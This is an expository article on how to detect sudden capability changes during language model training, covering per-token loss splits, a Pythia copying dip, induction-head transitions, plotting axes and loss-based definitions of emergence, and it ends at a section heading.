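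A researcher can solve this by comparing the mean loss on the answer tokens alone with the mean loss on all tokens of the same documents. Both losses are continuous and measured in nats, and they can be computed from the same forward passes. The two imaginary runs in the table have the same accuracy as each other at every checkpoint, and the same overall loss. Each answer is a single token, and the evaluator marks it correct if the model gives it the highest probability.

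| Checkpoint | Accuracy, both runs | Loss on all tokens, both runs | Loss on answers, run A | Loss on answers, run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3.00 | 1.00 | 3.40 |
| 2 | 3% | 2.95 | 0.85 | 3.30 |
| 3 | 41% | 2.90 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 44% | 2.86 | 0.58 | 1.10 |

In run A, the loss on the answers falls steadily, about three times as fast as the overall loss. Accuracy jumps between checkpoints 2 and 3 only because many right answers become more probable than a close alternative. In run B, the loss on the answers falls by 2.1 nats in that interval and by 0.1 in each of the others, so the model did improve abruptly on these answers. Accuracy and overall loss alone could not have distinguished the two runs.

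This comparison has limits too. The loss on the answers may fall because the model has learned the format of the test, in which case the margin between right and wrong options is a better guide. With only 300 single-token answers and the same assumed spread and correlation, the standard error of a change is about 0.05 nats, which is small enough for run B but too large to tell whether the decline in run A is perfectly even.

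An ability that jumps while overall loss falls smoothly may still be related to that loss. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), transformers of several sizes abruptly gained one recall ability, all at nearly the same held-out loss, about 0.065. So overall loss may fall smoothly through a level at which a particular ability tends to appear.

### A failure in Pythia while the loss was falling

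*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) gives the most useful worked example, in which an ability suddenly got worse. The paper tests how Pythia models complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is Mary, the name that appears once. Accuracy is how often the model gives the right name a higher probability than the other name, so guessing would score 0.5. The 160-million-parameter model started near 0.5, fell to 0.317 at step 2,000, and later became almost always right.

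The researchers checked whether something had gone wrong with the whole model at that point in training by measuring the loss of the same checkpoints on a fixed sample of the Pile, the collection of texts on which Pythia was trained. The loss fell throughout. The rates in the last column are calculated from their figures.

| Steps | Loss at start | Loss at end | Fall per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
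| 1,000 to 2,000 | 3.734 | 3.140 | 0.594 |
| 2,000 to 3,000 | 3.140 | 2.964 | 0.176 |
| 3,000 to 5,000 | 2.964 | 2.801 | 0.082 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 2.801 | 2.677 | 0.025 |

Dahiya and Blondin conclude that worsening loss on this sample cannot explain the failure, and the figures support them. They don't report the sample's size, but changes this large would be clear even with a few thousand tokens. It also matters little that the sample came from the training corpus, because by step 10,000 the model had gone through only about 7 per cent of its training and had probably not yet seen most of the sampled text.

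However, the loss fell fastest in the interval that ends at the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy. More than half of the improvement between steps 1,000 and 10,000 came by step 2,000. The control therefore rules out a general deterioration, but the model may have been changing quickly in many ways, one of which harmed this task. The fast fall could also be part of a smooth, slowing curve rather than a break, because an untrained model starts at around 10.8 nats and the loss must have fallen by about 7 nats in the first 1,000 steps. Measuring the loss at Pythia's earlier checkpoints would help to settle this.

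Other evidence suggests that much was changing at the time. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), a one-billion-parameter Pythia model's accuracy on a test of English grammar rose from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to over 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Pythia trains on about two million tokens per step, so 4 billion tokens is around step 2,000. Dahiya and Blondin also found poor performance on other tasks early in training. In a test where the model had to recall a fact about one of two places, accuracy fell from 0.567 at step 512 to 0.083 at step 3,000 before recovering to 0.917. On a task that required completing a date with a later year, two of three models scored below chance at step 1,000. A test of subject-verb agreement showed no sign of a similar dip.

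The researchers' explanation for the failure could account for the fall in both loss and accuracy. They identified a set of attention heads, components that carry information from one position in a text to another, which copied the repeated name towards the output. When they replaced the output of these heads with an average from other prompts, the model's preference shifted towards the right name. The head that later does most to lower the repeated name's probability was almost inactive at step 2,000 but strongly active by step 3,000. When they moved the fully trained version of this head into the step-2,000 model, accuracy rose from 0.317 to 0.687.

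Copying names that have already appeared is probably useful in most text, because people and places tend to come up again. If so, learning to copy would lower the average loss while making the model worse on sentences where the repeated name is wrong. Dahiya and Blondin tested a simple version of this idea by training tiny models on sequences of three symbols. Copying the last symbol was the right answer in at least 90 per cent of the examples. All ten models went through a period of below-chance accuracy on the remaining examples, where copying was wrong. A common rule with a rare exception is therefore enough to produce such a dip, but Pythia's dip may have arisen differently, and the researchers leave open why Pythia learned to copy first.

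### What a stricter comparison would add

Because the text sample in this study is separate from the test prompts, the loss on it shows that the model was getting better at predicting Pile text in general, but not whether it was getting better at predicting sentences about Mary and John. A stricter comparison would measure the loss on every token of the test prompts, and separately on the correct name, at the same checkpoints.

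The loss on the right name matters because the accuracy score depends only on which name has the higher probability. At step 2,000 the model gave the repeated name a mean probability of 0.0238 and the right name 0.0118. For nearly 99 per cent of the prompts, its most probable next token was neither of them. Suppose that at step 1,000 both names had a probability of 0.005. The right name's probability would then have more than doubled by step 2,000, so the model would have improved at predicting it, but the repeated name's probability would have risen even more. If the right name's probability had instead fallen, the model would have become worse at predicting it.

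*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), which studies rules that models learn and later lose, uses another control that would fit here. Some of its test items use a grammatical rule that conflicts with the model's prior expectation, and matched control items test the same rule where the two agree. If performance falls only on the conflicting items, the model has stopped applying the rule, whereas a fall on both kinds points to a more general drift. For the naming task, the controls would be sentences of the same style in which the more frequently mentioned name is the right continuation. A model that had only learned to copy should do well on these at step 2,000.

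The dip itself is well supported. It is not an effect of thresholding, since the mean difference between the two names' log probabilities also went from negative at step 2,000 to strongly positive by the end of training. It also survived changes to the run and to the prompts:

- **Nine further training runs.** Three changed the random seed, three the order of the data and three the initial weights. Accuracy fell below chance in all nine, with minimums between 14.7 and 36.3 per cent.
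- **New prompts.** With new names and new sentence templates, accuracy at the low point was 34.2 per cent. On 34 freely worded sentences it was 2.9 per cent, which is one sentence out of 34.
- **Longer names.** When each name was two tokens long and the researchers scored the whole name, the model preferred the right one in 7.5 per cent of cases at step 2,000 and 93.3 per cent at the end.
- **Choosing the low point.** Picking the worst of many checkpoints can exaggerate how bad it was. The researchers therefore chose the checkpoint with one set of names and tested it with another, and the same checkpoint came out lowest.

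They also trained another 160-million-parameter model and saved it every 50 steps around the dip, instead of every 1,000 as in the original run. Its accuracy was lowest at step 2,850, and its loss on the same text sample also fell across the checkpoints they measured. The comparison with loss therefore holds in two runs, while the other nine repeat only the dip. The original model's accuracy could have been lowest anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000, so the two minimums may be closer together than the recorded gap of 850 steps.

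### When several statistics shift under a smooth loss

Hong and Hong looked for agreement between several measurements instead of relying on one capability score. They trained a transformer of 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five seeds, and generated 30,000 characters of text at each checkpoint. Several statistics of this text changed together between epochs 230 and 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training text). The average length of correctly formed words began to climb from about 1.5 letters to 2.5, and the number of different non-words peaked. Hong and Hong describe the training and validation losses as smooth, though they do not plot them, and argue that a metric artefact could not make so many independent measures shift together.

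The measures all describe the same generated text and depend on the same classification of each word, which counts as correct if it occurs in Shakespeare and incorrect otherwise. Two of the main statistics are also linked by arithmetic. The researchers divided the text into windows of 21 words, counted the correct and incorrect words in each, and computed the index of dispersion, which is the variance of the counts divided by their mean. Rare events that occur at random should give an index of 1, and a lower index means the counts are more regular.

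They found that the index for correct words started near 1 and ended well below it, while the index for incorrect words did the reverse. They interpret this "dispersion flip" as a sign that the model had reorganised how it forms words. But every window contains exactly 21 words, so the two counts always add up to 21 and must have the same variance. Suppose each word is correct with probability q, independently of all the others. The variance of both counts is then 21q(1 − q), and the two indices are

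- correct words: 21q(1 − q) / 21q = 1 − q
- incorrect words: 21q(1 − q) / 21(1 − q) = q

As the share of correct words rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the first index falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.9. This reproduces the reported flip without any structure in the order of the words. The other main statistic measures how far the counts depart overall from the random pattern. Under the same assumption, it rises from almost zero to about 0.75 nats for correct words and does the reverse for incorrect words. Much of the apparent agreement therefore arises simply because the model was producing more real words.

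A steady rise in that share would not explain everything Hong and Hong observed. The index for correct words briefly returned towards 1 during the transition, and the number of different non-words rose before it fell. These curves are averages over five seeds, so chance in a single run is an unlikely explanation, but the way the researchers generated the text could be responsible. By default the model always chose its most probable next character, and small models that generate text this way often fall into repeating loops. A tiny change in the probabilities can send the model into a different loop and alter thousands of characters at once. Although the statistics look continuous, they depend on a long series of all-or-nothing choices, so they could shift abruptly even if the model's probabilities were changing smoothly.

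Fixed passages of Shakespeare would provide a better test. The researchers report, among other changes, that the model stopped producing the fragments "y" and "yo" and began to write "you". At each checkpoint, one could measure the loss on the letter "u" wherever "you" occurs in the passages and compare it with the loss on all their characters. If the loss on "u" fell abruptly while the overall loss kept to its trend, that would be evidence of a sudden change specific to completing the word. If both declined smoothly, the shift in the generated text would more likely have come from how the model chose each character.

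## What an average over all tokens hides, and how to split it

Mean loss gives every token the same weight, so a skill that matters on only a few tokens hardly affects it. Suppose a skill helps with 1 token in 10,000, and the loss on those tokens suddenly falls by 5 nats. That is enough to raise the probability of the right token from 0.5 per cent to 74 per cent, but the mean loss falls by only 5 / 10,000, or 0.0005 nats.

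### How much text it takes to see a rare skill

If a share f of tokens improves by Δ nats, the mean loss falls by fΔ. When a researcher tests both checkpoints on the same N tokens, the standard error of the change in the mean is s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the change on a single token. For the change to be three standard errors in size, the researcher needs

N = 9s² / (fΔ)²

With the spread and correlation assumed earlier for paired documents, s² is 0.9. With fresh documents at each checkpoint it is 18. For an improvement of 5 nats, this gives:

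| Share of tokens affected | Fall in mean loss (nats) | Tokens needed, same documents | Tokens needed, fresh documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.05 | 3,240 | 64,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005 | 324,000 | 6.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0005 | 32 million | 650 million |

Each time the skill becomes ten times rarer, the researcher needs a hundred times as much text. For the rarest skill in the table, testing all 154 Pythia checkpoints would mean processing about 5 billion tokens.

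Using more text would reduce the sampling error, but the researcher would still have to separate the skill's effect from the general fall in loss. In the 160-million-parameter Pythia run that Dahiya and Blondin studied, the loss fell by about 0.025 nats per 1,000 steps between steps 5,000 and 10,000. The rare skill would add 0.0005 nats to the fall over one such interval, so the researcher would have to know the expected fall to well within 2 per cent.

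A smooth average is therefore not evidence that nothing jumped. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) make the same point in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, where they expect the change in the loss curve to be microscopic when a model learns arithmetic.

### Many abrupt steps can add up to a smooth curve

The mean loss could fall smoothly even if every skill arrived abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that networks learn this way, acquiring knowledge and skills in discrete chunks called quanta. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) summarises the model as one in which a network learns the most useful quanta first, and how often it uses them declines as a power law.

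In an invented example, each token depends on exactly one skill, and skill number k is needed on a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of tokens. Learning a skill instantly cuts the loss on its tokens by 5 nats. The shares add up to 1, so after the model has learned the first n skills, it still lacks the skill needed for a share 1/(n + 1) of tokens.

| Skill learned | Share of tokens that need it | Fall in mean loss (nats) | Loss still to be removed (nats) |
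|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 in 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2nd | 1 in 6 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| 10th | 1 in 110 | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| 100th | 1 in 10,100 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |

The first few skills would produce visible steps in the loss curve. By the hundredth skill, each step would be as small as the one in the earlier calculation, and the curve would look smooth even though the loss on individual tokens would still drop by 5 nats at a time.

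More generally, if the share of tokens that need skill k is proportional to k^−(1+α), the loss still to be removed after n skills is roughly proportional to n^−α. This is a power law, like those measured for loss against model size. If the model must see a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, it learns skill k after a time proportional to k^(1+α), and the loss falls with training time t as t^(−α/(1+α)). *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that this theory predicts the effect of network size accurately but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. The paper proposes an alternative for adaptive optimisers, which adjust the step size for each weight. In this alternative, the model learns skills one after another at even intervals, so it learns rare skills sooner.

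Michaud and colleagues confirmed their prediction on toy datasets, but the evidence is weaker for language models. They used the models' gradients to sort behaviour into skills automatically and found that the skills' frequencies roughly follow the required power law, though they call this finding tentative. The smooth loss curve can't show whether each skill was learned suddenly, because skills that each improved gradually could add up to the same curve.

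### Sudden drops by task in an artificial language

Nobody has a full list of the skills in natural text. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, avoided this problem by inventing a language. It has a grammar, 900 entities (subjects and objects), 18,000 properties, and rules about which of them can occur together. For example, a man can walk but a telephone can't. They trained a small GPT-style transformer on three tasks. In 80 per cent of the data the task was to produce any valid sentence, in 10 per cent it was to put a scrambled sentence in order, and in 10 per cent it was to write a sentence using given words.

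The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around step 1,000, its success at matching verbs with suitable subjects and objects went from almost zero to near-perfect. Shortly afterwards, its scores on unscrambling and on using given words rose suddenly. The loss on each of these tasks dropped too, so the probabilities behind the scores also rose suddenly. The total loss fell more smoothly, which the researchers attribute to averaging.

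The dilution is mild here because unscrambling makes up a tenth of the data, so a drop in its loss lowers the total loss by roughly a tenth as much. A skill in ordinary text might be a thousand times rarer. The published curves are also averages over three seeds, and if the runs jumped at slightly different times, the averages would look smoother than any single run.

Both narrow tasks improved at about the same time because both depend on the same rules of the language. So when several abilities jump together, the model may have learned one rule they all depend on, rather than improved in general. Lubana and colleagues would reserve the word "emergence" for such cases, where several tasks improve at once because the model has just learned a structure in the data.

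### Loss can improve while accuracy stays flat

Mean loss can also mislead by falling when an ability doesn't improve. Marín (2025), in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, tested models from the OPT and Pythia families on 250 mathematics questions from MMLU. From the smallest OPT model tested (125 million parameters) to the largest (30 billion), loss on the answers fell from 3.1 to 2.1 nats, but accuracy stayed at 19 to 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four options. On arithmetic problems, loss fell by a similar proportion, but accuracy rose from 2.4 to 31 per cent.

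The loss figures don't establish Marín's conclusion that the models learned to give wrong answers confidently. They measure the probability of the right answer, whose geometric mean rose from about 4.5 to 12 per cent. If the answer is a single letter, a model that divided its probability evenly among the four letters would have a loss of 1.39 nats, lower than any of these models achieved. Much of the improvement could therefore come from learning the answer format, as in the earlier example with four options. Accuracy would then stay near 20 per cent if every model favoured the same letter whatever the question.

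The study is a weak basis for any claim about a ceiling. In another experiment in the paper, two of the OPT models score 50 and 44 per cent on MMLU, and Marín doesn't explain the difference. The study also compares finished models of different sizes. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found that tasks on which scores jump with model size can improve gradually within a run, so a pattern across sizes may not hold across checkpoints.

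### Splitting the loss by token type

The remedy for both problems is to sort the tokens of the fixed documents into groups and follow each group separately. If group g makes up a share f_g of the tokens and has a mean loss of L_g(t) at step t, then

L(t) = Σ f_g × L_g(t)

A researcher who followed the fixed-document procedure has already saved the loss on every token, so can split the average without running the model again. Useful groups might be digits that follow an equals sign, closing brackets in computer code, or words that have already appeared in the document. The researcher should define the groups by features of the text, and before looking at the curves, because a group chosen for its drop in loss at step 4,000 will always show that drop.

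Averaging the relevant tokens separately removes the dilution. For the skill that matters on 1 token in 10,000, a sample of 200,000 tokens contains about 20 relevant ones. Even if the change in loss varied between those tokens with a standard deviation of 3 nats, the standard error of their mean would be 0.67 nats, so a fall of 5 nats would be obvious. The same fall was barely detectable in the overall mean with 32 million tokens.

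Olsson and colleagues illustrate the method with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, comparing the loss on each token before and after an abrupt change early in training. The model became much better at finishing the name in "The Dursleys", which occurs several times in the passage. It became worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appears, because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" until then. These two effects would partly cancel in an average over the paragraph, although both came from the model's new tendency to copy.

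### The induction transition

Induction heads are responsible for this habit. Suppose "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and the model has just read "Mrs" again. An attention head in an earlier layer has recorded at each position which token came before it. The induction head, in a later layer, attends to the position where "Dursley" follows "Mrs" and raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. The mechanism needs two heads in different layers, so an ordinary model with only one layer can't form it. To identify these heads, Olsson and colleagues gave the models random sequences of tokens repeated twice and looked for heads that attended to the token they should copy and made it more probable.

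"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" investigates whether induction heads explain in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Its in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. The score is normally negative because later tokens are easier to predict, but the paper usually reports its absolute value. The researchers measured it for every checkpoint of every model on the same 10,000 texts, each 512 tokens long. Under the assumptions used above, the standard error of a change in the score would be about 0.013 nats.

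The gap was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a bump, a short period when it fell faster than before or after. Everywhere else, the loss fell more and more slowly. One-layer models showed neither the bump nor the rise in the gap.

How closely the researchers could time these events depended on the model.

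| Models | Size | Checkpoints per model | Spacing | Heads removed to test their effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | 1 to 6 layers | 200 | Every 50 steps, about 50 million tokens | Yes |
| Small, with MLP layers | 1 to 6 layers | 200 | Every 50 steps, about 50 million tokens | Yes |
| Full-scale | 13 million to 13 billion parameters | 14 or 15 | Each at twice the step number of the last | No |

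In the small models, the transition occurred between about 1 and 3 billion tokens, a range with about 40 checkpoints. The full-scale models have checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls within the window from 2.5 to 5 billion. The two largest models used bigger batches after the first of these checkpoints, so their later checkpoints are even further apart. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that coinciding events are weaker evidence when there are only 15 checkpoints. They also trained each model only once.

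The strongest evidence that induction heads cause the rise comes from ablations, in which the researchers removed one head at a time from a trained model and measured the score again. In small attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from these heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. The researchers consider the ablations only suggestive for small models with MLP layers, where attention and MLP layers can interact. They did no ablations on the full-scale models because of the cost.

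They also changed the architecture so that a head could compare the current token with the one before each earlier position, without help from another layer. With this change, one-layer models did develop in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner. The learning rate is a possible confound, because in the small models it was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the transition. But ordinary one-layer models followed the same schedule and had no transition, which helps to rule this out.

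### A score made of two losses

A difference between two losses can change because either one changed. In the table, three imaginary models start from the same point.

| | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Later tokens improve | 3.9 | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| Early tokens get worse | 4.3 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Both improve equally | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |

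The score rises by the same amount in the second and third rows, although one model learned to use its context and the other only got worse at the beginning of a text. In the last row, the model improves by one nat everywhere, but the score doesn't change.

Olsson and colleagues found that removing most heads other than induction heads raised the in-context learning score. They suggest that damaging ordinary prediction leaves more for the context to contribute, so a worse model can appear better at in-context learning. The score was also about the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters. The large model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, and the subtraction removes that advantage.

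The flat score after the transition is therefore poor evidence that in-context learning had stopped developing. Olsson and colleagues point out that the loss at token 50 kept improving, so keeping the gap at 0.4 nats probably required further learning. The evidence for the sudden rise is stronger. They plotted the loss at every position in the text, not just two. Before the transition, the loss largely stopped falling after about token 50, whereas after the transition it kept falling at later tokens. Choosing other positions for the score made little difference.

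### The score mostly measures copying

The rise in the score is real, but later work has questioned what the score measures. In-context learning often means few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several solved examples of a task and the model has to work out the next one. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) studied Pythia and GPT-2 models and separated induction heads from function vector heads, which carry information about the task that the examples demonstrate. The two kinds are distinct but correlated. Removing function vector heads damaged few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026) report in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* that Yin and Steinhardt also found that the in-context learning score depends heavily on induction heads and tracks few-shot performance poorly.

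Sahin and colleagues then tested the connection by changing the training. They trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens, using Pythia's settings. One was trained normally. For the other, HAPAX, they excluded from the training loss every token that an induction head could have predicted from an earlier repetition, which was 31.7 per cent of the tokens. These tokens stayed in the input, but predicting them correctly no longer lowered the loss, so training did much less to encourage copying.

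That percentage also helps explain why the induction transition shows up in the mean loss when most skills do not. If copying helps on nearly a third of tokens, an improvement of only 0.3 nats on each lowers the mean by about 0.1 nats, 200 times the effect of the rare skill at the start of this section.

HAPAX was 66 per cent less accurate than the ordinary model at continuing repeated random sequences. Its in-context learning score got worse during training instead of jumping. Yet it learned few-shot tasks whose answers can't simply be copied, such as naming a country's capital, at about the same time as the ordinary model. The researchers tested 34 such tasks. When they kept the right answer out of the examples in the prompt, HAPAX was more accurate than the ordinary model on 26 of the 28 tasks where the difference was statistically significant.

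The researchers then recomputed the score using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. On these texts the ordinary model's score rose gradually and didn't differ significantly from HAPAX's. The jump that Olsson and colleagues found was therefore mainly a jump in copying. Their definition allows for this, since they chose a broad measure and warned that it doesn't isolate particular behaviours.

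The results in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* call for caution because the main ones come from one seed for each kind of training, and because the intervention weakened copying without eliminating it. One head in HAPAX still scored above 80 per cent on the test for matching repeated text, compared with 12 heads in the ordinary model. A stricter version left 52.5 per cent of tokens out of the loss and reduced copying further. It beat the ordinary model on 16 of 26 tasks when the answer was absent from the examples, but on only 7 of 24 in the standard test. The researchers think the stricter rule also removed useful text unrelated to copying.

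### Predicting when the transition will happen

If the timing of the transition is predictable, researchers can save extra checkpoints around it and watch for other abilities that seem to jump only because copying has arrived. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2026), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula to 35 models. Here B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the number of tokens in each sequence:

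steps to transition ≈ T / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Model size had no significant effect. Doubling the batch size brought the transition forward by about 23 per cent in steps but delayed it by about 55 per cent in tokens, since each step used twice as many. In a separate experiment, repeating pairs of tokens more often in the text produced stronger induction heads but didn't change when the transition started. The heads never formed with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer.

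The formula isn't yet precise enough to predict a transition to within a few dozen steps. The paper gives two values for the constant T, e^13.26 (about 574,000) and 750,000. For Pythia, with 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per batch, these predict a transition near step 390 and step 510 respectively. The paper reports a correlation of 0.98 between predicted and observed timing in tokens, but some of that correlation is automatic, because both quantities grow with the number of tokens per step.

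The small models of Olsson and colleagues are a harder test of the formula. They were trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens with about a million tokens per step, so the formula predicts a transition around step 360 or 470, depending on T. Olsson and colleagues observed it between roughly steps 1,000 and 3,000. The formula has no term for learning-rate warmup, which lasted until about step 1,500 in those runs and may explain some of the delay. Anyone planning extra checkpoints should therefore spread them over a wide range of steps.

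### Finding groups nobody thought of

Splitting by token type works when a researcher already suspects which tokens matter, but an evaluator looking for an unfamiliar ability may not know. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that breakthroughs happen throughout training but that a single loss figure hides them, and they propose POLCA, a method for finding the groups automatically.

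Most of the change in a model's weights during training lies along a small number of directions. POLCA estimates how much the movement along each direction changed the loss on each example. It then clusters examples whose losses changed in similar ways at similar times. Separating the directions can reveal more than each example's own loss curve, because one change may make a token easier to predict while another makes it harder at the same time, and the two cancel out. On synthetic arithmetic and English text, Kangaslahti and colleagues recovered clusters that they could interpret as particular skills.

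An algorithm that groups examples by when they improve tends to produce clusters with sudden improvements, even if some of the pattern is noise, so the clusters need independent confirmation. A researcher can check a cluster by describing it in words, such as "additions in which a digit carries over", and then collecting new examples that fit the description. If the loss on the new examples drops at the same checkpoint, the clustering probably didn't create the jump.

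## Which quantity to put on the horizontal axis

Splitting the loss changes what a researcher plots on the vertical axis. The choice of horizontal axis also affects how abrupt a rise looks. A rise looks abrupt when it takes up little of the plot's width, and the same rise can take up more of the width on one scale than on another.

### Linear and logarithmic steps

On a linear axis, every training step takes up the same width. On a logarithmic axis, every doubling of the step number does. In a run of T steps, a change between steps a and b covers about (b − a)/T of a linear axis and ln(b/a)/ln T of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1. For a run of 143,000 steps, the length of Pythia's, this gives:

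| Steps over which the ability rises | Share of linear axis | Share of logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 7% | 5.8% |
| 70,000 to 140,000 | 49% | 5.8% |

The three rises look equally steep on the logarithmic axis, although the last takes seventy times as much training as the first. A linear axis instead squeezes the first 1,000 steps into 0.7 per cent of the width, so almost any change there looks sudden.

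An evaluator deciding how often to test a model needs a linear axis, because the cost of training depends on the number of steps, not the number of doublings. Tokens are a better unit than steps if the batch size changes during the run. If the batch size doubles, an ability that improves at a constant rate per token starts improving twice as fast per step.

A commenter on Järviniemi's (2024) forum post *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* suggested that all known phase transitions take up more than about 5 per cent of training on a logarithmic scale. The commenter put a question mark after the figure and used "phase transition" loosely, for anything like an S-shaped loss curve. In a run of 143,000 steps, 5 per cent of the logarithmic axis is a 1.8-fold increase in the step number, so a transition that started at step 1,000 would last at least 800 steps, and one that started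 at step 50,000 would last at least 40,000.

The induction transition in the small models of Olsson and colleagues fits this rule. It ran from about step 1,000 to step 3,000 of 10,000, which is 12 per cent of the logarithmic axis. But the percentage depends on where the axis starts. On a logarithmic axis that starts at Pythia's first token, steps 1,000 to 2,000 cover only 2.6 per cent. Late training would be the best place to look for exceptions, since neighbouring Pythia checkpoints around step 100,000 are less than 0.1 per cent of the logarithmic axis apart.

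### Loss as a measure of progress

Another option is to put the fixed-document loss on the horizontal axis instead of time, and plot each checkpoint's capability score against it. The loss axis is reversed so that training proceeds from left to right. The earlier comparison drew loss as a second curve over time, while this plot shows how good the model was in general, as measured by loss, when it gained the ability.

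The losses Dahiya and Blondin measured for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model show how much the choice of horizontal axis matters. The table divides steps 1,000 to 10,000 in three ways.

| Steps | Share of linear axis | Share of logarithmic axis | Share of loss axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 11% | 30% | 56% |
| 2,000 to 3,000 | 11% | 18% | 17% |
| 3,000 to 5,000 | 22% | 22% | 15% |
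| 5,000 to 10,000 | 56% | 30% | 12% |

The model's accuracy on the naming task was lowest at step 2,000. A fall in accuracy over the first interval would look abrupt on the linear axis and gradual on the loss axis.

### Models of different sizes at the same loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used plots of this kind in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* to test whether large and small models gain abilities at the same loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, in a four-to-one ratio, and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 other models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 to 500 billion tokens each. All the models used the same data mix, tokeniser and architecture.

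The twelve tests covered six kinds of task in both languages: answering factual questions from memory, choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, answering questions about a text, working out what a pronoun refers to, sitting exams and solving mathematical word problems.

Loss was a better guide than training compute to what a model could do. On all twelve tests, checkpoints with the same loss had about the same score, whatever the size of the model. When plotted against training compute, the scores of the three largest runs followed separate curves on most tests.

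Eight of the tests improved steadily over the whole range of losses plotted, starting at about 2.75. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, the GSM8K word problems and a Chinese translation of them. Their scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The researchers describe this rise as gradual, so they found a bend in the curve at that loss, which is a weaker result than a jump between neighbouring checkpoints.

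The evidence for a shared threshold comes from only three runs, because the 28 other models stayed close to guessing on these four tests. Du and colleagues checked the wider relationship between loss and scores on two other model families, LLaMA and Pythia. In each family, models of different sizes mostly followed the same curve, though the largest LLaMA model did worse than smaller ones at the same loss during the first tenth of its training. They could not use either family to test the threshold itself, because LLaMA's developers did not release intermediate checkpoints and even the largest Pythia model does no better than guessing on MMLU and GSM8K.

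### Continuous metrics and the level of guessing

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is a threshold metric, so it could have produced the bend. Du and colleagues therefore rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. On both metrics, models started to do better than guessing at about the same loss as they did on accuracy.

The Brier score had also been improving before that point, but only towards 0.75. A model scores exactly 0.75 if it gives each of the four options a probability of 25 per cent, and 1.5 on average if it always gives option A a probability of 100 per cent. It can therefore improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without learning anything about the subject, just by spreading its probability evenly across the options. Du and colleagues count only improvements beyond 0.75 as progress on the exam.

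Du and colleagues use the same reasoning to challenge Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's finding that jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score. They suspect that the published scores were divided by the number of options, because one score would otherwise be too good for the smallest model. If so, guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.19 and 0.16 on the four tasks, and only the largest model would do better. The smooth curves would then mostly show small models approaching the level of guessing. This reading is plausible, but it depends on Du and colleagues being right about how the scores were calculated.

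The tests with continuous metrics covered only the two exams. On GSM8K an answer gets credit only if the final number is right, so the scoring could still be causing the bend there.

### Emergence redefined by loss

Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower pre-training loss have it. Pre-training loss is the loss on the general text that a model learns from before any fine-tuning. With scores scaled so that guessing is zero, they write

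performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the pre-training loss, η is the threshold and f rises as L falls. Suppose that models with N parameters, all trained on the same number of tokens, follow the scaling law L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that remains however large the model is. The ability then appears at the size

N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

This would explain why Wei and colleagues saw abilities appear at particular model sizes. It also implies that a smaller model can gain the same ability if it trains long enough to bring its loss below η.

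The definition does not require performance to rise quickly once the loss falls below η. It may also cover more than the researchers intended. An untrained model with their vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens would have a loss of about 11 nats and could not answer trivia questions. The abilities that improved steadily as the loss fell from 2.75 must therefore have first appeared at a higher loss, so they may also have thresholds, outside the plotted range.

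### Why pre-training loss need not predict answers

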